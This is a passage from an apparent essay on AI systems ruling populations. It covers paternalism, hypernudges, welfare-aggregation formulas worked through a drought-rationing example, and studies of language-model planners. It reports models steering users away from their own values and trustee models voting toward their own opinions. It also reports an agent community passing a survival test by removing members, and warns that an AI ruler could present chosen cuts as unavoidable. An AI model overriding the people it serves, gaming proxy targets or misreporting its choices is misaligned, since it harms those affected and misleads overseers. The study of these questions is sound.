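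Conly replies that everyone, including legislators, makes the errors she describes, so a law that responds to them does not rank anyone below anyone else. She sees nothing disrespectful in admitting a weakness that all people have.

Her reply removes part of the insult when the lawmakers are human. An official may vote to ban cigarettes because he knows that he, too, ignores distant dangers, and the ban then restricts him along with everyone else. An AI ruler can't give her reply, because the ban doesn't apply to it and its reason for imposing the ban is that its judgement is better than people's.

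Still, being worse than a machine at something is not obviously insulting. People don't resent a calculator for multiplying better than they do, but a calculator doesn't take over its owner's decisions. In a 2000 paper on paternalism and contract law, Seana Shiffrin argues that a paternalist wrongs someone by taking over a matter that is properly that person's to control, on the ground that he would handle it better. He might be right about that and still wrong the other person, as Estlund's dietitian would if she gave her neighbour orders. If Shiffrin is correct, it makes no difference to Ines that the administrator thinks equally little of everybody's judgement.

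Personalised rules make the problem harder. Suppose the administrator learns that 700 of the 900 healthy residents handle transfers sensibly, and blocks transfers only for the other 200. This restricts far fewer people than a general ban, so it better meets Conly's condition that a rule's benefits outweigh its burdens. But it brings back the ranking that her reply was meant to avoid, because the administrator has marked out 200 people as less competent than their neighbours. A general ban would avoid singling them out, but it would also restrict the 700 people who don't need it.

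### Hypernudges

An AI ruler may be able to avoid force by using nudges, which change what people do without removing any of their options. For example, if an employer enrols everyone in a pension plan and lets them opt out, more people usually end up in the plan than if they had to sign up. In a 2017 paper, the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the word "hypernudge" for a nudge that software continually adjusts to each person's data. The software changes what a person sees in response to her behaviour and to trends across the whole population, and it passes the data back to the designer for other uses. Search results and social media feeds already work roughly like this.

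In the drought town, the administrator might have learned that Ines gives up on long forms in the evening and responds to messages about her daughter. When she tries to transfer her water after supper, it shows her a long form and a photograph of her daughter. In the morning it would have shown her something else. She can still transfer the water, but she probably won't.

Whether this interferes with her liberty depends on what liberty is. If it means having options that nobody blocks, the administrator has hardly interfered, apart from the time she spends filling in the form. The case against the hypernudge is much stronger on grounds of autonomy, which Dworkin's first condition also mentions. The administrator chose the form and the photograph because they work on Ines, and it would have chosen them whether or not they gave her a good reason to keep the water. A plain notice that two days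 without water can damage the kidneys would instead help her judge for herself.

Cass Sunstein, who with Richard Thaler is the best-known defender of nudging, thinks that general objections to it are pointless because nudges are inevitable. Every form has some layout, and every pension plan has some default. Koralus (2025) replies in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that people make many choices much the same way however the options are worded, and that some researchers find no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. Koralus also argues that calling every accidental influence "architecture" is misleading. Old cities have layouts that nobody planned, but this does not make urban planning inevitable. Koralus adds that a liberal government has to distinguish between what it does and what it fails to prevent, even if that distinction has no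 place in individual morality.

The last two replies matter most for AI rulers. A form that is badly designed by accident may influence Ines as much as the administrator's form does, but nobody is using it to control her. The doubts about whether nudges work are less reassuring, because they mostly concern nudges that are the same for everyone, and adjusting nudges to each person is an attempt to overcome that weakness.

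Sunstein requires nudges to be transparent and free of manipulation, which is harder to ensure with a hypernudge. An employee can read the pension form, compare it with a colleague's and complain about the default, whereas Ines sees a page that nobody else sees and that may be different tomorrow. Koralus fears that nudging on this scale would turn soft paternalism into "a kind of soft totalitarianism". He has in mind a system that goes well beyond a photograph and a long form and shapes most of a person's choices, so that fewer and fewer of her priorities are her own. Governments can use the same techniques to cut emissions, although the aim there is mostly to protect other people.

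### Compulsory moral advice

A ruler can also control people's private choices without having their good in mind. The ethicist Nikolaj Møller describes such a case in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* (2022). In his imagined year 2050, the law requires everyone old enough to be morally responsible to wear a smartwatch called a Philosopher King. It monitors the wearer's decisions and sends her instructions by telepathy, which she has to obey. The watches end greenwashing and reduce corruption. People are divided over the watches' role in private life, because the watches give moral guidance on almost everything, including food, friends and enemies, and meeting their demands often takes self-sacrifice.

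Most of this is not paternalism, because it fails Dworkin's third condition. If a watch orders its wearer to give her savings to famine relief, she will be poorer, and the watch does not claim otherwise. When a watch stops a company from lying about its emissions, it protects customers and the climate. The watches also forbid parents to have a son circumcised for religious reasons before he is old enough to decide, which, as a limit on the parents, protects the son. If a watch enforces a duty that benefits nobody, such as a ban on insulting the dead, it is only enforcing morality.

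But the watches also coach wearers to improve their moral character in the long run. If the reason is that a better character makes for a better life, the coaching is paternalistic. Dworkin calls this moral paternalism. It can look exactly like enforced morality from outside, but an order that only enforces morality would stand even if it did the wearer no good.

Saying that she knows what is good for her doesn't help a wearer object to a watch that enforces morality, because its orders are not given for her benefit. Mill's argument about the value of choosing applies both to these orders and to orders given for her own good, and Møller's story ends with a similar point. Some people in the story think the improvements were worth it, while others call the new world a mere shadow of the old one, but everyone agrees that something was lost when moral choices stopped being theirs.

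The essay begins with a voluntary version. Ann and Greg want a family but worry about the environment, so they ask an app what their own commitments require, and it tells them not to have a child. Møller thinks it can be reasonable to follow such advice if the app is the better moral judge, but the couple remain free to ignore it. In 2050 the advice could be just as good, but they could no longer decide that they want a child more than they want to live up to their commitments.

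### Guidance that people choose

Some AI researchers want language models to do more to improve people's lives without this kind of compulsion. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety work concentrates too much on preventing harm, and that developers should also build systems that help people flourish. The contributors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They accept that such systems could become paternalistic if they contain hidden beliefs about the good life, steer users towards a narrow set of values and present this as kindness. They therefore distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help her act on her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals for her. They also argue that users should be able to choose a system that simply follows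 instructions.

This in effect removes Dworkin's second condition, the absence of consent. If Ines asks the administrator in advance to refuse any rash transfers she tries to make, a refusal carries out her own plan. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimised for well-being, proposes similar safeguards. Users would choose how much a model pushes back, see its reasons and be able to override it. The paper concedes that opting in does not remove all paternalism. One reason is that the user still gets the developer's idea of well-being and can adjust it only within the settings the developer offers.

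An adviser can also be paternalistic by withholding help. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational AI systems should have a fiduciary duty to serve the user's best interests, as a lawyer does to a client. Critics expect such a system to refuse when a user asks which vape is best. The paper replies that a fiduciary gives guidance and is not a moral authority, but admits that it is hard to say which harms the system should prevent. A refusal barely interferes with a user who can ask elsewhere, but it interferes much more if everyone depends on the same system.

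An AI ruler is less able to offer these safeguards. Residents of the drought town cannot switch to another administrator the way a user can switch to another chatbot. The administrator could still make its protective rules optional and let Ines decide whether she wants protection from herself. It couldn't make the ration optional, because other people's water depends on it.

### Do language models override people?

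Researchers have tested what language models recommend when a person's wishes conflict with what seems good for her, but no one has put an AI system in charge of a real population to see how paternalistic it becomes.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether models try to correct people's values. In 500 simulated requests, a user states a very unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, and must choose between it and a conventional benefit, such as money. A model loses points for steering the user towards the benefit. The 25 models tested averaged only 42.1 per cent. Meta's models averaged 56.2 per cent and Anthropic's 25.1 per cent, the lowest of any developer, although Anthropic's models supported users' agency most across the benchmark's six behaviours overall. They did best, for example, at declining to make important life decisions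 for users, so a developer can evidently train a model to leave decisions to people without training it to accept their reasons.

Another language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed moderately with the average human rating and better than individual raters agreed with one another. A bigger problem is that few people would give up money for palindromes, so a model may question the choice only because it looks like a mistake, which is also why Mill's officer stops the man at the bridge.

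Medicine offers more realistic conflicts. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models and 25 physicians in the United States 50 cases with two medically reasonable options each. One case is about whether to hold a patient against their will in a psychiatric emergency. Each option promotes (+1), violates (−1) or is neutral (0) towards autonomy (A), the patient's benefit (B), the avoidance of harm (N) and justice (J). If Δ is the difference between the two options on a value, and p is the share of answers that favour the first option, the method finds the weights w that best fit

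log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J.

It then converts the weights into shares that add up to 100 per cent. A decision-maker who keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes, however poorly it serves other values, gets a high share for autonomy.

The physicians as a group gave autonomy a 43.7 per cent share. Four models (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave it between 6.1 and 12.8 per cent. The other eight were no further from the group's overall priorities than most individual physicians were. The low figures do not prove paternalism, since a model can also override a patient for the sake of other people. The exact shares also depend somewhat on who labels the options. When other physicians relabelled them, only half the models kept the same top value, although the models furthest from the physicians were mostly the same.

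The models' consistency may matter more for AI rulers. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of the physicians chose the same option, but most models almost always gave the same answer when Chandak and colleagues repeated a case. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can find another doctor, but a single model that decided for everyone would apply the same priorities to every patient.

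Other medical tests give mixed results. According to *PrinciplismQA* (2025), most models do best on autonomy and justice, and often put a patient's wishes ahead of the best medical outcome. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) gave three older models 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy. The models matched the majority of five physicians in only 22 to 27 cases. In one case, Gemini approved non-urgent surgery on a nine-year-old because it was in her best interest, without considering that her parents had to consent. After the researchers reworked the prompts using the same 44 cases, the models matched the physicians in 38 to 40, but the improvement would probably be smaller on new cases. A low score also doesn't necessarily indicate paternalism, because a model can disagree with the physicians by deferring to a patient too much.

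*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) may explain some of the variation. The models it tested chose options favouring autonomy or the patient's benefit more often when the case named an individual or a medical team as the decision-maker than when it named a committee, in which case they leaned towards justice. A model that respects a patient's wishes when advising her might therefore give them less weight when deciding for an institution, which is much closer to what an AI ruler does.

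In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four AI models vote on policies on behalf of 100 invented Americans. As "delegates", the models predicted how each person would vote. As "trustees", they estimated how each outcome would affect the person's welfare over time and voted for the better one. Alexander's AI delegates, which vote as a better-informed voter would, fall between the two.

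On contested issues, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards the model's own opinion. The share of votes that matched it rose from 63 to 83 per cent for GPT-4o and from 57 to 72 per cent for Claude Sonnet. Support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. On questions where experts largely agree, such as cutting carbon emissions, the trustees moved towards the experts, but all four models already shared the experts' view. The experiment therefore can't show whether the trustees judged people's interests better or just voted for the models' existing opinions. The votes changed most for Republicans and people on low incomes, so a government of such trustees would overrule some groups more often than others in the name of their own good.

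## Adding up welfare across a population

Even a trustee that judged every resident's interests perfectly would have to decide what to do when those interests conflict. If an AI ruler maximises a score, somebody has to choose the formula that combines the welfare of a thousand people into one number.

### Four formulas and three plans

Suppose the drought administrator knows how much welfare each resident would have under any plan, on a scale from 0 to 100. Write w₁ for the welfare of the first resident, w₂ for the second, and so on up to wₙ. The council could tell the administrator to follow any of these rules:

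- *The sum.* Maximise w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ. This is the utilitarian formula.
- *The priority-weighted sum.* Maximise f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ), where f rises with welfare but ever more slowly, so a unit of welfare counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. If f is the square root, raising a person from 10 to 11 adds about 0.15 to the score, and raising a person from 60 to 61 adds about 0.06.
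- *The worst-off rule.* Make the smallest w as large as possible.
- *The sufficiency rule.* Set a threshold for a decent life and make the number of people below it as small as possible. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that it matters morally whether people have enough, not whether they have equal amounts.

The administrator has three plans. Plan A gives each of the 900 ordinary residents 60 units of welfare and each of the 100 patients 30. Plan B gives them 63 and 10, and plan C gives them 57 and 50.

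| Formula | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 57,000 | 57,700 | 56,300 | B |
| Sum of square roots | 7,519 | 7,460 | 7,502 | A |
| Sum of natural logarithms | 4,025 | 3,959 | 4,030 | C |
| Welfare of the worst-off | 30 | 10 | 50 | C |
| Number of people below 40 | 100 | 100 | 0 | C |

Moving from A to B gives 900 people three units each (2,700 in all) and takes 20 units from each of 100 patients (2,000 in all). The sum therefore goes up by 700, although the patients lose two thirds of their welfare. The square root and the logarithm both give priority to the worse off, but they lead to different plans, so someone has to decide how much priority the worse off should have, as well as whether they should have it.

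The sufficiency rule depends just as heavily on its threshold. At 40 it favours C. At 20 it can't distinguish A from C, because neither plan leaves anyone below the threshold. At 62 it favours B, the only plan under which the ordinary residents meet the threshold. Counting only how many people fall below the threshold can also favour making some of them worse off. If the threshold is 40 and all 100 patients are at 30, the administrator can halve the number below it by taking ten units from each of 50 patients and giving them to the other 50.

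The worst-off rule has the opposite fault of giving no weight to anyone except the worst off. Starting from plan C, it would require lowering every ordinary resident's welfare from 57 to 51 to raise every patient's from 50 to 51.

Perfect forecasts would not help the council choose between these rules, since all of them use the same forecasts. The choice is a moral one, and people make it before the system runs, even if they don't notice. For example, a programmer who adds up the welfare figures because that is simplest has chosen plan B.

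Medicine has no agreed formula for rationing either. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) lists principles that ethicists have proposed, including producing the most benefit, treating people equally, favouring those who are useful to others, and helping the worst off first. Asking the public might not settle this. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes that researchers who tried to combine people's preferences about kidney allocation into automated systems found that the answers varied widely and that individuals were inconsistent.

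### The separateness of persons

John Rawls made the most famous objection to adding up welfare across people in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person who goes to the dentist accepts some pain now to avoid more later, which is sensible because the same person benefits. Rawls thought utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society as if it were one person. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, a chapter of an online utilitarian textbook, quotes his conclusion that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Under plan B, a patient who drops from 30 to 10 gets nothing in return, because all the gains go to other people.

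The objection does not lead directly to another formula. McKerlie (2020) observes in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* that Rawls used the separateness of persons to support equality, while Robert Nozick used it to support individual rights. In the drought town, equality favours plan C, but Nozick's answer would depend on who owns the water. If every resident owned an equal share of the reservoir, giving the patients extra water without their neighbours' consent would violate the neighbours' rights, however much it helped the patients.

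Utilitarians reply that they do not need to treat society as one big person. According to the textbook chapter, the reasoning behind Rawls's charge is hard to pin down, since many arguments for utilitarianism don't start from one individual's choices. The economist John Harsanyi gave one argument for utilitarianism in the 1950s. In it, someone must choose a plan without knowing which of the thousand residents she will be, with an equal chance of being each. Her expected welfare is 57 under A, 57.7 under B and 56.3 under C. If she wants the best prospects for herself, she chooses B, and she can do so without treating the residents as one person.

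Rawls also asked people to choose without knowing who they would be, but he denied that they should calculate odds. He thought it would be reckless to risk an intolerable life for a slightly better one when there is no second chance. Someone who agrees with Harsanyi about the odds could still refuse B, judging that three extra units do not justify a one-in-ten chance of ending up at 10. The real patients were already ill when the rationing began, so they never took this gamble.

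Utilitarians can also point out that every plan makes some people worse off for the sake of others. Compared with B, plan C takes six units from each of 900 people and gives them nothing in return. So B cannot be wrong just because it leaves losses uncompensated. If B is worse than C, it must be because the patients' losses are larger or because the patients already have less.

### The transmitter room

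T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), argued that the size of each person's loss is what matters. In his example, heavy equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to go off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury won't get worse if he waits. If the viewers' annoyance at missing fifteen minutes counts for anything, then with enough viewers it will add up to more than Jones's suffering, which would favour leaving him there. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

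His explanation is that a principle has to be justifiable to each person separately. Nobody suffers the audience's combined annoyance, so each viewer can object only to her own. Jones can object to an hour of agony, so he has the strongest individual complaint. On this view the administrator should compare one patient with one ordinary resident. A patient's 20 units outweigh a neighbour's three, which rules out B and, by the same reasoning, favours C over A.

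A priority-weighted sum is still a sum, so Scanlon's objection applies to it. If the drought town had 1,211 ordinary residents instead of 900, with everything else the same, B would also have the larger sum of square roots.

The utilitarian philosopher Alastair Norcross replied to arguments of this kind with the example of speed limits. A lower limit would save some lives, and a higher one saves a great many people a little time. Most people think a government may allow the higher limit, so they accept that small benefits to many can outweigh a few deaths. A defender of Scanlon can answer that each driver accepts a small risk in exchange for a benefit to herself, so the policy can be justified to each of them in advance. This answer also shows that adding up welfare is least troubling when a ruler makes thousands of small decisions with different losers each time, because nearly everybody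 may end up better off over the years. The water administrator, by contrast, takes from the same 100 identified people every day.

Some philosophers take a position in between, where smaller losses count against a larger one only if each is close enough to it in size. A thousand broken legs might outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. This view fits many people's judgements, but an AI ruler would need an exact cut-off, and there is no obvious way to find one.

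### The utility monster

Nozick's best-known objection to utilitarianism, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is about a "utility monster", a being that gains more welfare from any resource than others lose by giving it up. A ruler that maximised total welfare would give the monster all the water and let everyone else die of thirst.

Most actual people, however, benefit less from each additional unit of a resource. A first glass of water does a thirsty person more good than a tenth. The essay *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* explains that this is why utilitarians usually favour fairly equal shares, although they place no value on equality itself. The argument works well if people are much alike, but the patients differ from their neighbours. If plans A and B use the same amount of water, the water that gives the patients 2,000 units of welfare gives the ordinary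 residents 2,700, so the healthy majority is in effect a very mild utility monster. The economist Amartya Sen made this objection to utilitarianism in 1973. If a disability makes someone get less welfare from every unit of income, a utilitarian would give her less income than a healthy person, when she seems to deserve more.

Derek Parfit doubted that Nozick's example proves much. To outweigh billions of people, the monster's life would have to be millions of times better than the best life anyone has known, and he thought nobody can imagine this even dimly. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell replies differently, by imagining a monster that starts out in massive suffering, which resources relieve extremely efficiently. Asking others to make sacrifices for this monster no longer seems outrageous, and Chappell thinks this should make people rethink the original objection. But a priority-weighted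 sum and the worst-off rule would also favour helping a being in agony, so this case does little to support the plain sum over its rivals.

Parfit's reply may not hold for artificial minds. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in 2021 that digital minds, if they can have welfare, might get far more of it from the same resources than humans do. Adelstein's proposal to let such minds vote would give them political power without settling how much their interests should count when welfare is added up.

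### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Nobody in practice has the kind of scale the administrator has used so far, on which one unit means the same for everybody. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Ines's choices can show that she prefers the orchard to her health, and her willingness to take risks can show roughly how strongly. But doubling all her welfare figures would not change any of those choices, so they cannot determine the size of her unit.

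A small change in units can alter which plan has the highest total. If one unit on a patient's scale is worth 1.5 of a neighbour's, the totals become 58,500 for A, 58,200 for B and 58,800 for C. Plan C has the highest total whenever a patient's unit is worth more than 1.35 of a neighbour's. A ruler that could not exclude an error of 35 per cent in comparing the units would have no firm basis for choosing B, even if everybody agreed that the sum is the right formula.

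The formulas require different comparisons between people. The sum requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss, but not knowing who is better off overall. The worst-off rule requires only knowing who is better off, and a priority-weighted sum requires both. Judging who is better off is often easier than comparing gains and losses. Most people would be confident that a patient who cannot run her dialysis machine is worse off than a neighbour with a brown lawn, even if they couldn't say by how much.

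When welfare is measured by asking people how they feel, two people who both answer "six out of ten" may mean different things. A patient who has been ill for years may report that she is fine because she has lowered her expectations. And if the ration depends on the answers, residents have a reason to exaggerate.

Mechanism design is the study of rules under which people with private information still do what the designer wants. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, give the example of an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. A bidder gains nothing by misstating what the item is worth to her, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. The town could sell water this way and get honest bids. But a bid measures what someone is willing to pay, which depends on how much money they have, so a rich man who wants water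 for his garden could outbid a poor woman who needs it for her dialysis machine.

### When the measure becomes the target

An AI ruler will therefore have to maximise a proxy, something it can measure, and hope that welfare goes up with it. The usual warning about proxies is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

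Suppose the administrator measures the town's welfare by the number of people the clinic admits for dehydration. In an ordinary summer this is a decent guide. Delivering water to sick residents would lower admissions, but so would closing the clinic on the hottest days. An official who considers few policies might think only of the deliveries. A powerful optimiser searches many more, so it is more likely to find policies that lower admissions without helping anybody.

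Measurement error alone can cause the same problem, even if no policy is perverse. A policy's measured result, M, is the sum of its true effect on welfare, W, and error, E. Choosing the policy with the highest M favours policies with a high E as well as those with a high W. If W and E are independent and follow bell curves of equal width across policies, then on average half of the chosen policy's measured advantage over a typical one is error. If errors can occasionally be enormous but real improvements cannot, nearly all of that advantage may be error.

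A collective target can itself be a poor proxy for welfare. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a community of language-model agents lives off a shared resource and passes the main test if it completes every round and loses nobody to poverty. It can pass even after deliberately removing some of its own members. The study records those removals separately and warns that survival in this sense does not mean the community is still whole. An administrator told only to make the resource last would have no reason to record the removals.

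### AI planners before language models

Researchers have built AI systems that choose economic policies for simulated societies, and in some cases for real people playing games. The early ones used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The designer has to define that score first, and so makes the same kind of moral choice as the town council.

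*The AI Economist* (2020) trained a planner to set income taxes in a simple simulated world. Its inhabitants, also learning systems, gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the planner's score as total income before tax multiplied by equality. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everybody has the same to near 1 when one person has everything.

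Multiplying total welfare in the drought town by (1 − Gini) gives 54,300 for A, 52,930 for B and 55,670 for C, so this score ranks C highest. Applying the same formula to litres would count the patients' larger ration as inequality and give the administrator a reason to take it away. The AI Economist's score used income, and its simulation had no inhabitants with special needs.

The planner's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and total income by 16 per cent over the best-known alternatives, which included rates from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The planner set higher top rates and larger subsidies for low incomes, so high earners lost directly. Some poorer inhabitants also lost part of their earnings, because taxing the rich lowered the prices of wood and stone. Inhabitants learned to shift income between tax years to pay less tax. When human participants played a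 version of the game, the planner no longer did better than Saez's rates on the main score, but it still did on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

Saez's formula also has a moral judgement inside it. In one form, the best marginal tax rate at a given income is

(1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

Here e measures how much people reduce their earnings when taxes rise, and a describes how thinly incomes are spread above that level. Both are matters of fact, whereas G is the value society places on an extra dollar for people above that level, compared with a dollar for the average person. If a is 1.5 and e is 0.25, the best rate is 73 per cent when G is 0 and 57 per cent when G is 0.5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar point about the AI Economist, whose ranking of tax policies depends on the chosen definition of social welfare. The ranking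 also depends on the assumption that people can't respond in ways the simulation leaves out, such as emigrating.

Google DeepMind used people's votes to judge rules for sharing money. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) describes a game in which players with unequal starting funds pay into a common pot, which grows and is then divided among them. The baseline rules divided it equally, in proportion to what each player paid in, or in proportion to the share of her own funds she paid in. DeepMind trained a planner to find a rule that players would vote for, and the resulting rule won majorities against the baselines. It favoured players who had started with less and gave little to those who held back their money, so those who lost out were mostly free riders and rich players who paid in a small share of their funds.

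Winning a majority is a different goal from raising welfare. If each resident of the drought town voted for the plan that was best for them, B would win by 900 votes to 100.

### A planner that rations a common pool

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the administrator's problem. Four players share a pool of 200 units over 40 rounds. In each round, a planner decides how much to give each player, who keeps some and returns the rest. Whatever players return grows by 40 per cent, but the pool cannot exceed 200. If the pool runs out, everyone gets nothing for the rest of the game. The planner's goal is to maximise the total that all players keep.

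The team first tried simple rules on real players. When the planner gave everyone equal amounts, people took advantage of one another and only 5 per cent of games lasted to the end. When it gave players amounts in proportion to what they had just returned, 60 per cent of games lasted, but at least one of the four players had always stopped receiving anything. A player who returned nothing got nothing in the next round, so they had nothing to return and could never get back in.

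The trained planner produced a total about 150 per cent higher than the best of these rules, with much less inequality than the proportional rule. It cut off players who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It shared most equally when the pool was full and was harshest when the pool was low. This worked in a game where everyone could repay and had equal needs. A patient who uses her water for dialysis has none to return, so a planner that followed the same policy would cut her off when the reservoir ran low.

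Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates the planner by mixing equal and proportional shares. The weight on equal shares is (R/200)²², where R is the size of the pool. When the pool is full, at 200 units, everyone gets the same share. At 190 units the weight on equal shares is about a third, and at 150 it is practically zero. A newly trained planner earned players a slightly larger total than this rule, but players clearly preferred the rule and rated it fairer and easier to understand. So players cared about more than the sum that the planner maximised. The comparison was not quite even, though, because the researchers had explained the rule to players but told them only the planner's objective.

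*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to networks where each person is also a local pool shared by neighbours. Its planner can only decide how to return each pool's resources to the local group, and it aims to increase cooperation and sustain the supply.

### Language models that set taxes and budgets

In more recent experiments, language models play the planner and often the population as well. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a small Llama model to set taxes for 100 simulated American workers. It measured social welfare by dividing each worker's utility by her pre-tax income and adding up the results. In one test, the model's taxes raised this score by 93 per cent over current US federal rates. A grid search based on Saez's approach, starting from the model's tax schedule,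 raised it by 114 per cent.

Dividing utility by income is a strange way to favour the poor, because the score can rise when someone becomes both poorer and less satisfied. A worker with a utility of 8,000 and an income of 80,000 adds 0.1 to the score. If higher taxes make her work less, so that her income halves and her utility drops to 6,000, she adds 0.15.

Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off than the other two. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose under some planners and drifted under bad ones.

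In *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a language model set taxes for 50 simulated households over ten years. The score was average wealth multiplied by equality. Over the long run, the model scored higher than US tax rates, Saez's formula and a market without taxes, mainly through greater equality. It gave this up when output fell sharply. Under the model's taxes, prices rose by about 8 per cent a year, faster than under Saez's formula. The score did not include inflation, so it gave no direct incentive to protect people on fixed incomes.

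In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) made 20 language models the "sovereign allocator" of jobs among 12 smaller models of unequal ability. The score multiplied how equally the jobs were distributed by the number of successes per unit of cost. Most allocators gave far more jobs to some workers than to others, and weak workers lost out. Shi and colleagues call this a strong utilitarian preference, but both "strong" and "utilitarian" fit poorly. They treat each job a worker receives as welfare, so total welfare is the number of jobs handed out. That number rises when a worker fails and the allocator has to reassign the job, so a utilitarian allocator would have favored workers who were likely to fail. The models' preference for output was also limited. A simple rule that sent jobs to the best performers scored 122 on efficiency, while no language model scored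 above 70. On the combined score, choosing workers at random beat 15 of the 20 models.

Small changes in instructions also changed who got the work. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening the models with penalties for inequality, or promising rewards for equality, raised the score by 0.08 on average. A government that shortened its AI ruler's answers to save money could unintentionally make rationing harsher.

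In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas, and gave them no formula for doing it. The models gave pensions about 15 per cent in Spain and 14 per cent in Germany, when the real share is between 40 and 45, and gave housing about four times its real share. Pensioners would have lost the most. But the comparison exaggerates the gap, because the real shares for pensions, health, families, unemployment, disability and housing already add up to nearly the whole budget, while the models also had to pay for education, justice and the environment. The prompt also mentioned housing shortages in both countries. The experiment does show that a model given no formula still ranks people's claims. GPT-4o gave pensions about 8 per cent of the budget in both countries, while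 Claude gave them 26 per cent in Spain and 20 in Germany.

### Simulated subjects

Simulated households are a poor substitute for the real people affected when governments cut what they receive. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, gave money to 20 of 100 language-model agents in a simulated Nepalese town. Two simulated weeks later, the agents still held 96.7 per cent of it, whereas human households typically spend between a fifth and a half of a windfall. Replacing the underlying language model changed every outcome the team measured. A planner that tested emergency grants on this population would conclude that the grants hardly help shopkeepers, and might reach a different conclusion with another language model.

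*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that simulated societies can also respond to rules differently from human groups. In a game where players pay into a shared fund, eight of eleven models initially contributed about as much as people do. But allowing players to punish each other, which raises contributions in human groups, lowered them in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible. An AI ruler needs to predict how people will respond to its rules, and these simulated societies are least reliable at predicting this. Koster and colleagues got much better predictions by training their virtual players on records of real people playing the same game. To predict responses to drought rationing this way, an AI ruler would need records from towns that had already lived under the rationing rules.

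## Meeting a target by cutting what people receive

An AI ruler can also impose austerity, a deliberate cut in what people receive to meet a collective target. Economists often use the word for tax rises meant to reduce a government's deficit as well, but the narrower sense fits a ruler whose main power is over rations or benefits.

Austerity differs from rationing under unavoidable scarcity, where no decision could give everyone the usual amount. It also differs from redistribution, which takes from some people to give to others without changing the total. Suppose the drought town's reservoir holds 6 million litres and rain is due in 60 days. The town can use 100,000 litres a day, enough for 190 litres for each of the 100 patients and 90 for each of the other 900 residents. If people normally use more than this, the shortfall is unavoidable scarcity. If the administrator then takes a litre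 a day from each ordinary resident to give each patient nine more, it is redistributing water. But if the council orders that 1.2 million litres remain in the reservoir when the rain comes, it imposes austerity, cutting the daily supply by 20,000 litres to 80,000 to meet its target.

The daily supply would also drop to 80,000 litres if the administrator planned for 75 dry days instead of 60. Whether that is prudent rationing or austerity depends on how likely late rain is. A ruler that both forecasts the rain and sets the ration can easily present a cut it chose as one it had to make.

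### The case for austerity

The usual defence of austerity has four premises:

1. The government has to meet the target.
2. Cutting what people receive is the least bad way to meet it.
3. The cuts share the burden fairly.
4. The hardship is temporary.

A government that says it has to meet a target needs evidence of what would happen if it missed by a little or by a lot. If the reservoir runs dry a day before the rain, patients may die, so the town has a strong reason to make the water last. The extra reserve of 1.2 million litres needs a separate reason, such as fighting fires, and 1.1 million might do nearly as well. Savings figures in a budget are usually more like the reserve, because a government that saves 95 per cent of what it planned has to borrow slightly more.

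Showing that cuts are the least bad way to meet a target requires comparing them with the alternatives. Suppose the town's old pipes leak 25,000 litres a day. Repairing them would save more water than the whole cut, but an administrator that controls only valves and fines cannot choose repairs. Economists disagree about how the alternatives compare for national budgets. Alesina, Favero and Giavazzi argue in *Austerity* (2019) that reducing deficits by cutting spending damages the economy less than raising taxes does. Blanchard and Leigh, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, found in 2013 that forecasters had underestimated how much budget cuts were harming growth in Europe. Both findings are about national output, so neither shows how the cuts affected the people who lost benefits.

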